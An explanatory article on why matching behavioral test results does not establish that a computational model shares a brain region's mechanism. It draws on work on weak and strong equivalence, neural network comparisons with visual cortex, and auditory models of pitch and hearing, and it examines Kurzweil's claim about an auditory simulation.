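# Behavioral and mechanistic equivalence in validating brain-inspired models

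## What do behavioral equivalence and mechanistic equivalence mean?

Behavioral equivalence and mechanistic equivalence are two standards for judging whether a computational model matches the system it models. Two systems are behaviorally equivalent when they give the same outputs, including the same mistakes, for the same inputs. They are mechanistically equivalent when they produce their outputs through corresponding parts, states and causal steps. The difference matters in psychology and neuroscience because researchers often validate computer models of brain regions with the tests that psychologists give people. Matching results do not by themselves establish that the model works the way the brain region does, though the inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for that conclusion about a simulation of the auditory system.

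Many of these tests are psychophysical. The experimenter varies a physical property of a stimulus, such as the intensity of a tone or the contrast of a pattern, and measures how people's judgments change. The approach is as old as experimental psychology, which *Mind, Body, World* (Dawson, 2013) traces back to Gustav Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) and a book by Wilhelm Wundt.

Researchers have sometimes guessed a mechanism correctly from people's judgments alone. In 1856 James Clerk Maxwell showed that mixtures of at most three primary colors can reproduce any color a person perceives. Hermann von Helmholtz then proposed that color vision depends on three kinds of nerve fiber with overlapping sensitivities, but admitted that the theory had no anatomical basis. According to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, twentieth-century experiments found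 that basis about a hundred years later by measuring the pigments and electrical responses of cone cells in the retina, rather than color judgments.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists have older names for the two standards. Procedures that give the same output for the same input are weakly equivalent; if they also go through the same intermediate steps, they are strongly equivalent. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. An observer guesses that for any input n it computes

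(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the guess holds up: the computer returns 727 for 7 and 2528 for 8. Then the programmer comes along and explains that the program really ends with + (2n − n). No input will ever separate the two programs, yet they do different things. Given a 6, the program in the observer's guess adds 6 to 120. The programmer's version doubles 6 to get 12, takes 6 away again, and adds what is left to 120. At some point the computer holds a 12 that the simpler program would never have produced.

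Buller defines two weakly equivalent procedures as strongly equivalent if they meet two conditions. First, every intermediate state S that a system occupies in running one procedure has exactly one counterpart f(S) in running the other. Second, whenever one procedure takes the system from S₁ to S₂, the other takes it from f(S₁) to f(S₂). The 12 has no counterpart, so the two programs are only weakly equivalent.

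Flanagan thought we should probably accept both descriptions as genuine explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller disagrees and has the stronger argument. Either description can be used to get the right number, but they contradict each other as hypotheses about what this computer is doing, so at most one of them is true.

The example also shows that matching on a finite set of tests doesn't guarantee behavioral equivalence. A program that returned its input would have matched the computer on 1 through 5, but missed by 120 on 6.

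### Evidence about the steps in between

Psychologists can learn about intermediate steps without examining the brain directly. The classic demonstration is a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg of Bell Telephone Laboratories reported in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). He showed eight subjects a random series of one to six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. Subjects pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 percent of test trials, so their answers contain almost no information about how they arrived at them.

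One way to do the task is to compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn and stop at a match. Another is to go through the entire list every time before responding. Both give the right answer on every trial, but they should take different amounts of time. With s digits in memory, both need s comparisons when the test digit is absent. When it is present, the procedure that stops early needs only (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average, so its "yes" responses should slow down half as steeply as its "no" responses as the list grows.

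Instead, each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds, and a straight line accounted for 99.4 percent of the variance in the mean response times. For lists of two to six digits, the slopes for "yes" and "no" differed by 3.1 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.2. A second experiment, in which people kept the same set of digits in mind for many trials, gave nearly the same result. Sternberg concluded that people scan the whole list even after they have found the match. He pointed out that this seemingly wasteful scan could be efficient if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan.

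The inference is not conclusive. Sternberg could rule out parallel models in which all the comparisons start together and run independently, because response times in such models cannot rise so steeply. But theorists later showed that parallel comparisons can produce the same straight line if each one slows down as the list gets longer, and researchers have argued over this task for decades. A response time is still an external measurement, so it narrows the set of candidate procedures but may leave more than one.

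Sternberg's measurements are an instance of what the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called relative complexity evidence: a good model should find the same problems hard that people find hard. Pylyshyn listed two other kinds of evidence for strong equivalence, and *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* gives examples of both. Error evidence concerns the particular mistakes a system makes. People who glimpse a letter are more likely to take an E for an F than an F for an E, which makes sense if the visual system assembles letters from strokes and sometimes misses one. Intermediate state evidence concerns the stages on the way to an answer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a participant think aloud while working out which digits the letters stand for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. They charted the participant's progress as a graph of 238 states, inferred 14 rules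 from it, and built a simulation that accounted for about 80 percent of the graph. (Since the rules came from the same record, the 80 percent measures fit and not prediction.)

Buller sees a problem with each kind of evidence. If weak equivalence already covers errors, then weakly equivalent models make identical errors, and those errors cannot help us choose between them. This is true by definition, but it matters less in practice than it sounds, because a model may match people's correct answers yet make different mistakes, which would rule it out. His doubt about thinking aloud is more serious, because a person who reports noticing that a rule of logic applies is reporting the result of many smaller steps, and different procedures could have produced that result.

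A program alone doesn't determine response times, because the same procedure can run quickly on one machine and slowly on another. Comparing a model's step count with a person's reaction time therefore requires an assumption about how the brain carries out each step. Buller concludes that research into the procedures of human cognition has to be done together with research into the brain.

### A ladder of claims

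When someone reports that a model matches a brain, then, they could mean several things. From weakest to strongest:

1. The two give the same results on the tests that somebody ran.
2. They would give the same results on every input in some stated domain, which is behavioral equivalence proper.
3. They have the same representations, meaning that the patterns of activity that stimuli evoke inside them correspond.
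4. They follow the same algorithm, passing through corresponding intermediate states in the same order.
5. They have the same physical implementation.

Experimenters can directly observe only whether two systems behave the same way on the inputs tested. They have to infer agreement on all other inputs from those results. Claims about representations require measurements from inside both systems and a method for comparing them, such as representational similarity analysis, which tests whether the two systems treat the same stimuli as similar. Requiring the same physical implementation is a much stronger condition than most modelers want. An artificial heart, for example, does the job of a heart with different materials.

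A stricter kind of equivalence does not always imply a weaker one. Two systems that run the same algorithm on the same input must give the same output, but systems with the same representations can still give different outputs because they may use those representations differently.

The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, from 1982, fit this scheme. The computational level specifies which problem a system solves, and so covers its overall mapping from inputs to outputs. Agreement in results, whether on a few tests or on every input, belongs to this level. Representations and algorithms belong to the algorithmic level, and physical parts belong to the implementational level. Strong equivalence is a claim about the algorithm, but Pylyshyn also required the two systems to build their algorithms from the same basic operations.

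### Networks, visual areas and the noise ceiling

Artificial neural networks have replaced the symbol-manipulating programs that Pylyshyn had in mind as the main candidates for models of perception. A network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units form layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. Training adjusts the weights until the network can perform a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) point out that neuroscientists often describe real visual neurons in the same terms as these units, with the rate of electrical spikes as the output.

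Researchers most often compare such networks with the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas on which object recognition depends. It runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Many V1 neurons respond to edges at particular orientations. A simple weighted readout of IT activity can recover an object's identity, position, size and pose. The obvious comparison is between the networks' early layers and V1, and between their late layers and IT.

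Neural responses vary even when the image stays the same, and no model can predict that variation. A model's score should therefore be judged against the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the variability of the data. Cao and Yamins set this ceiling by how well one animal's neurons predict those of another animal of the same species. If one monkey's neurons predict another's with a correlation of 0.8, a network that also reaches 0.8 has done as well as a second monkey would, even though its score is below 1.0.

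### How much detail does "same mechanism" require?

A claim that two systems share a mechanism means little without a stated level of detail. No two monkeys have the same neurons with the same connections, so no two brains share a mechanism at the finest level. If the entire visual system is described only as something that recognizes objects, then anything that recognizes objects shares its mechanism. The interesting claims use a level of detail between these extremes, and philosophers disagree about which level that is.

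In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed an influential standard by which a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it maps plausibly onto the mechanism responsible. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities and organizational features of that mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. A formula whose terms correspond to nothing in the brain fails this standard even if it predicts every data point. The usual objection, which *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) repeats, is that the standard may be too restrictive for present-day computational neuroscience because it seems to require a fairly direct correspondence between parts. The units of an artificial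 network, for example, do not fire spikes or respond to drugs that act on neurons.

Cao and Yamins agree that a mapping is required but argue that an abstract model can provide one. They note that experimenters already leave out most of the biology when they record averaged spike rates, so modeling the same quantities is no less mechanistic. They replace the requirement of close resemblance with two conditions.

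One requirement is that the model must run, meaning that it takes new inputs of the kind the real system receives, such as the pixels of an image, and produces the behavior in question. A diagram with one box per brain area fails this requirement because it leaves out too much detail to recognize anything.

Their other condition governs the mapping, which must be of the same kind that researchers need to map one animal's brain onto another's. For higher visual areas this is usually a linear mapping:

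nᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ mⱼ(x)

Here nᵢ(x) is the response of neuron i in one monkey to image x, the mⱼ(x) are the responses of neurons in the same area of another monkey, and the weights aⱼᵢ stay fixed across images. To test a model, researchers replace the second monkey's neurons with the units of a network layer. A huge network with a single hidden layer could in principle approximate the behavior of a deep one, but it would fail this test because it has nothing that corresponds to the successive visual areas.

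A model can match the behavior of a single cell and still fail these conditions. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input-output behavior of a detailed biophysical model of a cortical neuron, and it did so accurately on data not used in training. Cao and Yamins deny that the network is a mechanistic model of the cell, because its seven layers do not correspond to seven subsystems in the neuron and its units do not correspond to molecules or groups of molecules.

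*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) treats a mechanistic explanation of a trained artificial network as an algorithm plus a mapping that locates the algorithm's variables in the network's neurons. Running part of the computation in the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same state as translating first and then running the algorithm. This is similar to Buller's condition that the steps correspond, but here many neurons can together stand for one variable.

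Cao and Yamins doubt, however, that the brain always has the kind of algorithm Marr hoped for, a short procedure whose variables have clear psychological meanings. There may be no such short procedure between spike rates and behavior. If they are right, asking whether a network and the ventral stream run the same algorithm may amount to asking how well their activity corresponds, stage by stage, at the chosen level of detail.

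That makes the choice of a linear mapping very important, and Cao and Yamins admit that the choice is provisional. One reason to use a linear mapping is that V4 in one animal resembles V4 in another, up to such a mapping, far more than it resembles IT in the same animal. But the mapping can be too loose. A weighted mixture of edge-detecting cells need not detect edges, and a linear mapping can raise or lower the share of cells that respond to faces, which is a real feature of IT. When Cao and Yamins wrote, no experiment had recorded enough neurons from enough animals on the same images to determine how strict the mapping between two brains should be, and therefore how strict it should be between a brain and a model.

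## Why does passing a behavioral test not settle the mechanism?

A behavioral test covers only some inputs, and explanations that fit the same observations equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new ones (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025). Testing more inputs helps with that problem, but no number of inputs can separate systems that are weakly but not strongly equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence fits several incompatible theories.

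Buller argues that if one algorithm turns the inputs into the right outputs, indefinitely many others do too. Adding unnecessary steps produces a new one, as Flanagan's programmer did with 2n − n. Buller objects that picking the simplest algorithm that works assumes the brain computes efficiently. Sternberg's subjects apparently kept scanning a list after finding the match, which is some evidence that the brain doesn't.

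Networks that learn the same task from the same kind of training can also differ internally. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten copies of a language model, Pythia-160m, whose training differed only in the random seed. One task was to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, where the correct completion is the other name. All ten copies got 91 to 99 percent right. To find which attention heads (components that move information between words) carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activity of chosen heads with their activity from a run on a different sentence, then checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Changing the answer more than 90 percent of the time took one head in two copies, two heads in four copies, and three heads in three copies. In the remaining copy, the smallest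 set the search found had five heads.

These copies match only in accuracy and may well make different mistakes. But He and colleagues also built two tiny networks that match exactly. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other, and in the other, the signal travels down a chain. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later gets the same probabilities from both, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single unit in the middle distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

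Examining a network's internals doesn't always identify its mechanism either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which learned to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the researchers found perfect implementations of both candidate algorithms they tried.

### Multiple realizability

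Multiple realizability, a related idea in philosophy of mind, is that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. In 1967 Hilary Putnam used it against the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. In *The nature of mental states*, he proposed that pain is instead a functional state of the whole organism, defined by its role in the organism's organization regardless of its chemistry. A mammal and an octopus can both be in pain, or hungry. In a passage reproduced in *Putnam on identity theory*, he argues that the brain-state theory fails if even one such state has a different physical correlate in the two animals.

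Fodor (1974) made the same case for sciences other than psychology. One of his examples, which Elffers (2019) discusses in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, is payment. People can pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signed check, and physics has no single category that covers all three.

If Putnam and Fodor are right, being made of silicon doesn't stop a network from sharing an algorithm, or even a mental state, with a person. But their examples assume a shared functional organization and vary the material. Giving the same answers as a person doesn't establish that a model shares that organization.

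### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an extreme case of behavior that does not reveal the mechanism behind it. The paper argues against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

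Block's machine can handle anything the judge types, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun.

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. This is his reply to the obvious objection that the machine would be too large to build. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, more than there are particles in the universe.

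That reply is fair for his purpose, but someone testing a real model wants to know which rivals could actually exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Stuart Shieber calculated in his post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that the laws of physics would let a memorizing machine keep up for a few seconds at most. A long, sensible conversation therefore practically rules out a stored table, but it doesn't rule out everything else that differs from a human mind. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a smaller stock of replies with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. He thinks it might do as well as most people, because they get bored and stop listening.

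In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. Who is right hardly matters for the question of mechanism, since nobody thinks people talk by looking up whole conversations.

### Guest and Martin's reconstruction

Few researchers would say outright that a match with human data proves a shared mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that people who compare networks with brains often reason as if it did. They translated claims from published papers into formal logic, and the pattern they found starts from a conditional:

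If a model correlates with human behavioral or brain-imaging data (P), then it does what humans do (Q).

Researchers then observe that a model correlates with the data and conclude that it does what humans do. This form of argument, modus ponens, is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Any fault must therefore be in the premises.

Accepting the conditional also commits a researcher to modus tollens, the inference from "not Q" to "not P". If a model does not do what humans do, it should not correlate with human data. But when a network fails in ways humans don't, for instance on adversarial images, researchers tend to say that it needs different training or an extra component instead of drawing that conclusion. Guest and Martin ask why researchers readily use the conditional in one direction but avoid it in the other.

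If a model correlates with human data but doesn't do what humans do, the researchers can hardly conclude that the correlation doesn't exist, because they have already measured it. They have to reject the assumption that a model that correlates with human data does what humans do. This supports their larger point that passing a behavioral test doesn't settle the mechanism.

Guest and Martin think the sensible premise is that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Given that premise, a correlation doesn't prove that the model does what humans do, and concluding that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Their example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that both tell the time and look identical from the front, though one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Someone who assumed that clocks with the same face have the same mechanism would wrongly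 conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

It is less clear how many researchers commit the fallacy. Guest and Martin quote some authors who write that a network "explains" brain responses and others who write only that a model "may" be a good analog. The syllogism is a reconstruction, and it may be a poor standard for judging these authors because some of them could reasonably reject its first premise.

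### Confirmation by degrees

A natural reply is that scientists don't deduce theories from data, but use data to judge how probable a theory is. Guest and Martin accept part of this. They don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and they point out that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Shieber (2006) takes a similar approach to conversation, requiring a pass to provide statistical proof instead of logical proof.

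Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | same mechanism) / P(pass | different mechanism)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that shares the human mechanism would pass a test with probability 0.9, and a model with a different mechanism would pass with probability 0.6. A pass then multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so someone who was 20 percent confident of a shared mechanism should become 27 percent confident. If a model with a different mechanism would pass with probability only 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds by 18, and the same person's confidence should rise from 20 percent to 82 percent.

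A model with the right mechanism is as likely to pass a hard test as an easy one. Passing is therefore stronger evidence for that mechanism when rival mechanisms are more likely to fail. Buller's standard is similar: data are relevant to a theory only if they help to choose between it and its competitors. Contravariance is the claim that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions. If true, it would give a reason to expect rivals to fail harder tests.

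Failing a test is also evidence about the mechanism. On the easier test, a model fails with probability 0.1 if it has the shared mechanism and 0.4 if it has a different one. A failure therefore divides the odds that the mechanism is shared by 4, which is a bigger change than a pass would produce. A researcher who counts the passes but explains away the failures discards the more informative results.

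Passes on similar tests also add much less evidence than independent passes would. Ten independent passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by about 58, but a rival that passes the first few hearing tests will probably pass similar ones for the same reason. If perfect imitators make up a tenth of the initial probability of "different mechanism", no number of passes can raise the odds more than tenfold. For the matched pair that He and colleagues built, the ratio is exactly 1 on every input-output trial, so the evidence never accumulates.

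Guest and Martin warn that probabilistic inference is subject to the same constraints as deductive inference. They have a point, because a probability such as 0.6 that a model shares the brain's mechanism needs a basis, and nobody can list all the possible mechanisms. Writing "may" instead of "does" won't provide that basis. Researchers can, however, build some plausible rival models and give them the same test. If the rivals also pass, the original model's pass is only weak evidence that it shares the brain's mechanism.

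### Good fits from flexible models

A model can also pass because it could have been adjusted to fit almost any result. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that psychologists give theories with free parameters too much credit for fitting data closely. A good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, or whether they were ever likely.

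In Flanagan's computer example, the observer guesses a polynomial of degree five. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, so one can be found to fit any six outputs, and fitting the first six was no evidence for the guess. The evidence came from the formula's correct predictions of the next two outputs, which could have been wrong.

Roberts and Pashler found no theory, in psychology or elsewhere, that had won support mainly through good fits and then led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three from psychology and three from other fields, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the examples from other fields were good practice, because it was clear how the data might have contradicted the theory, and that the psychological ones had various flaws.

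Task-optimized networks have huge numbers of adjustable weights, but training sets those weights to perform a task, not to reproduce human judgments. Human-like errors in such a network are therefore a prediction that could have failed. Researchers regain the flexibility to fit human data when they try many networks and report the best match, or when they fit new weights to connect the network's units to that data.

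### Two kinds of reverse engineering

Many researchers describe building and testing brain-inspired models as reverse engineering the brain. In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij object that the phrase covers two incompatible activities. One is copying a substance, as Europeans tried to do with Chinese porcelain for centuries before the alchemist Johann Böttger made true, hard-paste porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A potter can check a copy by comparing its properties with the original's, and each further match is a reason for confidence.

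The Soviet Union and its allies set out in 1967 to clone IBM's System/360, and they had a working machine by 1971. The clones had to run IBM's software and give the same outputs, but their circuitry could differ. One model, the ES-1040, had a combination of features found in no single IBM machine.

Guest and colleagues argue that neuroscientists who call the brain a computer, but judge models by accumulating correlations, are treating it like porcelain. They consider correlation "utterly misleading" for computers. Two identical laptops can show unrelated pixels because their owners are doing different things, while a laptop and a cheap single-board computer can play the same video on different hardware.

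The laptop example proves less than intended, because experimenters give the brain and the model the same stimuli, and two identical laptops running the same program on the same input would agree. Measurements of internal states also matter to a computationalist who seeks strong equivalence. The video example is better because it shows again that matching output does not determine the mechanism. The historical examples also give reason for caution, since both the porcelain makers and the Soviet engineers relied partly on industrial espionage, and researchers cannot get the plans of a brain that way.

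Even if the same cognitive process can be realized in different physical systems (multiple realizability), the physical details are still worth studying. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) compare cognitive scientists to someone working out the rules of chess by watching people play. People can play chess with coconuts, so the rules don't depend on the shape of the pieces. But an observer who notices that the front-row pieces on an ordinary board look alike has a good clue that they move alike.

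## What do auditory models show when they pass human hearing tests?

Kurzweil (2006) cited a simulation of the auditory system as evidence that scientists can already model parts of the brain. He described detailed models of 15 regions of the auditory cortex by unnamed scientists on the West Coast. Psychoacoustic tests (psychophysical tests that use sounds) gave "very similar" results for the simulation and for people. Kurzweil took this to show that once researchers have data on a brain region, they can fairly quickly describe it mathematically and therefore simulate it, though he added that it did not prove the models perfect.

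Kurzweil made a stronger claim in a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, replying to a critical review by Kevin Shapiro. He wrote that the results resembled those of the same tests "applied to actual brain regions". But hearing tests measure whole people, not individual brain regions. A person's answers depend on the ear, the brainstem, the cortex, attention, and how sure the person wants to be before reporting a tone, so matching results can't show that each of the 15 simulated regions is right.

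### Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory pathway

Kurzweil almost certainly meant the work of Lloyd Watts, chairman of a California company called Audience. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil credits Watts with a software model of about fifteen regions of the human auditory system, and again calls its results on psychoacoustic tests very similar to people's. "Auditory system" is the better description. On a mailing list for hearing researchers, Watts (2008) listed five structures whose signals his software computed, and four of them (the cochlea, cochlear nucleus, superior olivary complex and inferior colliculus) lie below the cortex.

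According to *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts, 2007), Watts built working models of separate parts of the auditory pathway between 1998 and 2002, with help from eight auditory neuroscientists, and checked them with the scientists who had done the original research. Audience then used this work to remove background noise from phone calls. Its system first splits sound into frequency channels, much as the cochlea does, and then measures properties that people use to tell sounds apart, such as pitch, onset and direction. It groups components with similar properties, selects the group that belongs to the speaker's voice, and converts that group back into sound.

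Watts acknowledges that Audience's system differs from the brain in three ways. It uses conventional digital representations instead of spikes, it runs on fast silicon instead of slow biological hardware, and it reconstructs the audio, which the brain doesn't do, because the person at the other end of the call needs to hear it. These are sensible choices for a phone, but they mean that the system isn't mechanistically equivalent to the auditory pathway at the level of spikes, and that its last stage, reconstruction, has no counterpart in the brain. Watts also estimated that a realistic model of the pathway might be complete between 2015 and 2020, so he evidently didn't think he had one when Kurzweil made his claim.

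Watts's paper reports no psychophysical comparison with people, and the abstract of Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, doesn't mention one either. Watts's slides for a 2008 talk include one listening test, in which people rated the quality of phone calls with the noise suppression on and off. They were judging the system's output, whereas in a psychophysical comparison the model would have to be the listener. Kurzweil gives no stimuli, thresholds or references. He may have seen unpublished results, since the slides list him among the company's investors and advisers.

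The only specific result Kurzweil mentions, in 2002, is that the system could pick out a voice from a particular location. People can do this, but engineers can also do it with an array of microphones and no model of the brain. Without published data, his claim doesn't establish even that the model and people gave the same results on the tests that were run.

### How a hand-built model takes a hearing test

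Other researchers have published the kind of comparison that Kurzweil described. Many of their models are hand-built, meaning that someone designs each stage to imitate a known part of the auditory system. Osses Vecchi, Varnet and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of eight human auditory models of monaural processing*, ran the same sounds through eight of them. The stages are roughly these:

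1. Filters for the outer and middle ear strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. (Some models leave these out.)
2. A bank of filters imitates the cochlea, where each place along a membrane responds best to a particular frequency.
3. A stage for the inner hair cells turns vibration into an electrical signal. The simplest version sets negative values to zero and smooths the rest. At high frequencies this keeps the envelope, the slower rise and fall in the sound's strength, and loses the individual cycles.
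4. A stage for the auditory nerve responds strongly when a sound begins and less strongly as it continues.
5. A stage for the brainstem and midbrain responds to the rate at which the envelope fluctuates.
6. A decision stage turns all this into an answer.

In a masking test, for example, noise makes a tone harder to hear. The model receives two bursts of noise, one containing a faint tone. Its decision stage compares the model's internal response to each burst with a stored template of the response to a tone, and picks the burst that matches better. The experimenter lowers the tone's level until the model's accuracy falls to a fixed rate. That level is the model's threshold, which the experimenter can compare with a person's.

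Ghitza (1989), in *Evaluation of a Physiologically Based Auditory Model Using Psychophysical Data*, ran two other classic tests on a model whose cochlear filters came from recordings of nerve fibers in cats. One tested which combinations of frequency and intensity sound equally loud, and the other tested critical bands, the ranges of frequency within which the ear pools sound energy. Ghitza compared the model's results with human measurements from 1933, 1956 and 1959, and the comparison suggested ways to improve the model. This is a modest but good use of behavioral data, though a mismatch doesn't show which stage of the model is at fault, and here it could also reflect a difference between cats and people.

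A match can be just as hard to interpret, because the eight models contain quite different cochleas. In four of them, a filter centered on a frequency of *f* hertz has a bandwidth of about

24.7 × (4.37*f*/1000 + 1)

hertz, which comes to 133 Hz for a filter at 1000 Hz. Two others use a formula that gives only 79 Hz. The models also disagree about loud sounds. In a 2015 model by Verhulst and colleagues, the filters are on average six times as wide at 100 decibels as at 40 decibels. In a 1997 model by Dau and colleagues, the width doesn't change at all. Yet researchers have used both kinds of model to simulate how well people detect tones in noise, so success on such a task wouldn't tell us whether real cochlear filters widen with level.

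Osses Vecchi and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' purposes. The most detailed models simulate the mechanics of the cochlea so that researchers can study how its properties arise, and one took more than five minutes to process a second of sound. The simplest, called "functional-effective" in the study, are designed to predict people's behavior and simplify the physiology. The study compares the models with one another and not with human data, so it doesn't rank them by accuracy.

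The decision stage gives modelers still more freedom. One of the eight models can include noise in the signal and in memory. Both make the model worse at the task, so they can bring an oversensitive model down to human thresholds. Oxenham (2023), in *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch*, notes that some models of pitch generally outperform people when the envelope provides the only cue, and that modelers have needed somewhat ad hoc assumptions to fix this. As Roberts and Pashler argue, a good fit is less impressive if the modeler could have adjusted the model to fit something else.

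### Networks trained on hearing tasks

Task-optimized networks remove some of this freedom, because their training doesn't use human judgments. In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognize words and kinds of music. According to slides by McDermott (2021), a coauthor, the word task required choosing among about 600 words, and the comparison with people covered 21 listening conditions. The best network did as well as people on both tasks and made human-like errors without being trained to.

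Kell and colleagues then used the activity of the network's units to predict functional MRI responses to sounds in each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. These predictions were substantially better than those from a standard hand-built model of the auditory cortex. Intermediate layers best predicted responses in primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound, and later layers best predicted responses in the areas beyond it. The best network also had shared early stages that split into separate branches for speech and music. Kell and colleagues suggest that the cortex may be organized similarly, but the split emerged from a search for good performance on only two tasks, and the brain performs many more.

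In *Deep neural network models of sound localization* (2022), Andrew Francl and Josh McDermott gave networks simulated human ears and trained them to locate sounds in virtual rooms with echoes and noise. Like people, the networks relied on differences in timing and level between the two ears and gave extra weight to the start of a sound. Networks trained without echoes, without noise or on unnatural sounds behaved less like people.

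### The case of pitch

The most detailed study of this kind concerns pitch. When a singer holds a note at 200 Hz, the sound contains a fundamental frequency of 200 Hz and harmonics at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. The whole waveform repeats every 5 milliseconds. People hear the same pitch even without the 200 Hz component. The brain could work out the pitch from where the cochlea responds along its length (place). It could also use the timing of spikes, because auditory nerve fibers tend to fire in step with the sound wave (phase locking).

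Researchers have argued about place and time for well over a century, and Oxenham gives a mathematical reason why the question is so hard to settle. Place theories resemble an analysis of the sound's power spectrum S(f), the amount of energy at each frequency. Theories based on timing often use the autocorrelation R(τ), which measures how similar the sound is to a copy of itself delayed by τ. Each can be computed from the other:

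S(f) = ∫ R(τ) cos(2πfτ) dτ

Any change to a sound that alters one therefore alters the other.

In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) combined an existing, detailed, hand-built simulation of the auditory nerve with a trained network, without building either theory into the model. The simulation produced the firing rates of 100 nerve fibers for a 50-millisecond clip of speech or music in background noise. The network received these rates and had to choose the clip's fundamental frequency from 700 options between 80 and 1000 Hz. The researchers made 2.1 million clips, used 80 percent for training, and trained 400 networks with different architectures.

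They then took the ten networks that did best on the remaining clips and put them through five classic experiments with synthetic tones. None of these tones had appeared in training. The human results were as follows:

- People notice small differences in pitch best when a tone contains low-numbered harmonics.
- Shifting the harmonics in time relative to one another affects pitch judgments only when the tone lacks low-numbered harmonics.
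- Adding the same number of hertz to every component shifts the pitch, but only if the tone contains low-numbered harmonics.
- Mistuning a single low-numbered harmonic by a few percent also shifts the pitch.
- People do poorly with "transposed tones", high-frequency tones whose envelope carries the timing of a low-frequency tone.

The networks reproduced all five results at least qualitatively, but they differed from human listeners in some ways. For example, they needed the fifth harmonic or a lower one to discriminate well, while people can manage with somewhat higher ones. Mistuning a harmonic also shifted the networks' answers less than it shifts people's.

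The other 390 networks are also useful because they are plausible alternatives that a behavioral test should be able to tell apart. In four of the five experiments, networks that were better at estimating pitch in natural sounds gave more human-like results. In the experiment with transposed tones, however, all 400 networks showed the main human result, however well they estimated pitch. Passing that test is therefore almost no help in identifying which of the 400 is most like a person.

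### Changing the ear and the training sounds

Researchers can easily change a network's simulated ear or the sounds it learns from, whereas they cannot rebuild a person's cochlea or raise a child among unnatural sounds. Saddler and colleagues retrained the ten best architectures after making one of these changes. They then measured each network's threshold, the smallest difference in fundamental frequency it could reliably detect.

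| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Phase locking up to only 1000, 320 or 50 Hz, instead of 3000 Hz | Thresholds were clearly worse and less human-like |
| Phase locking up to 6000 or 9000 Hz | Little change |
| Cochlear filters twice as wide | No significant change in the best thresholds |
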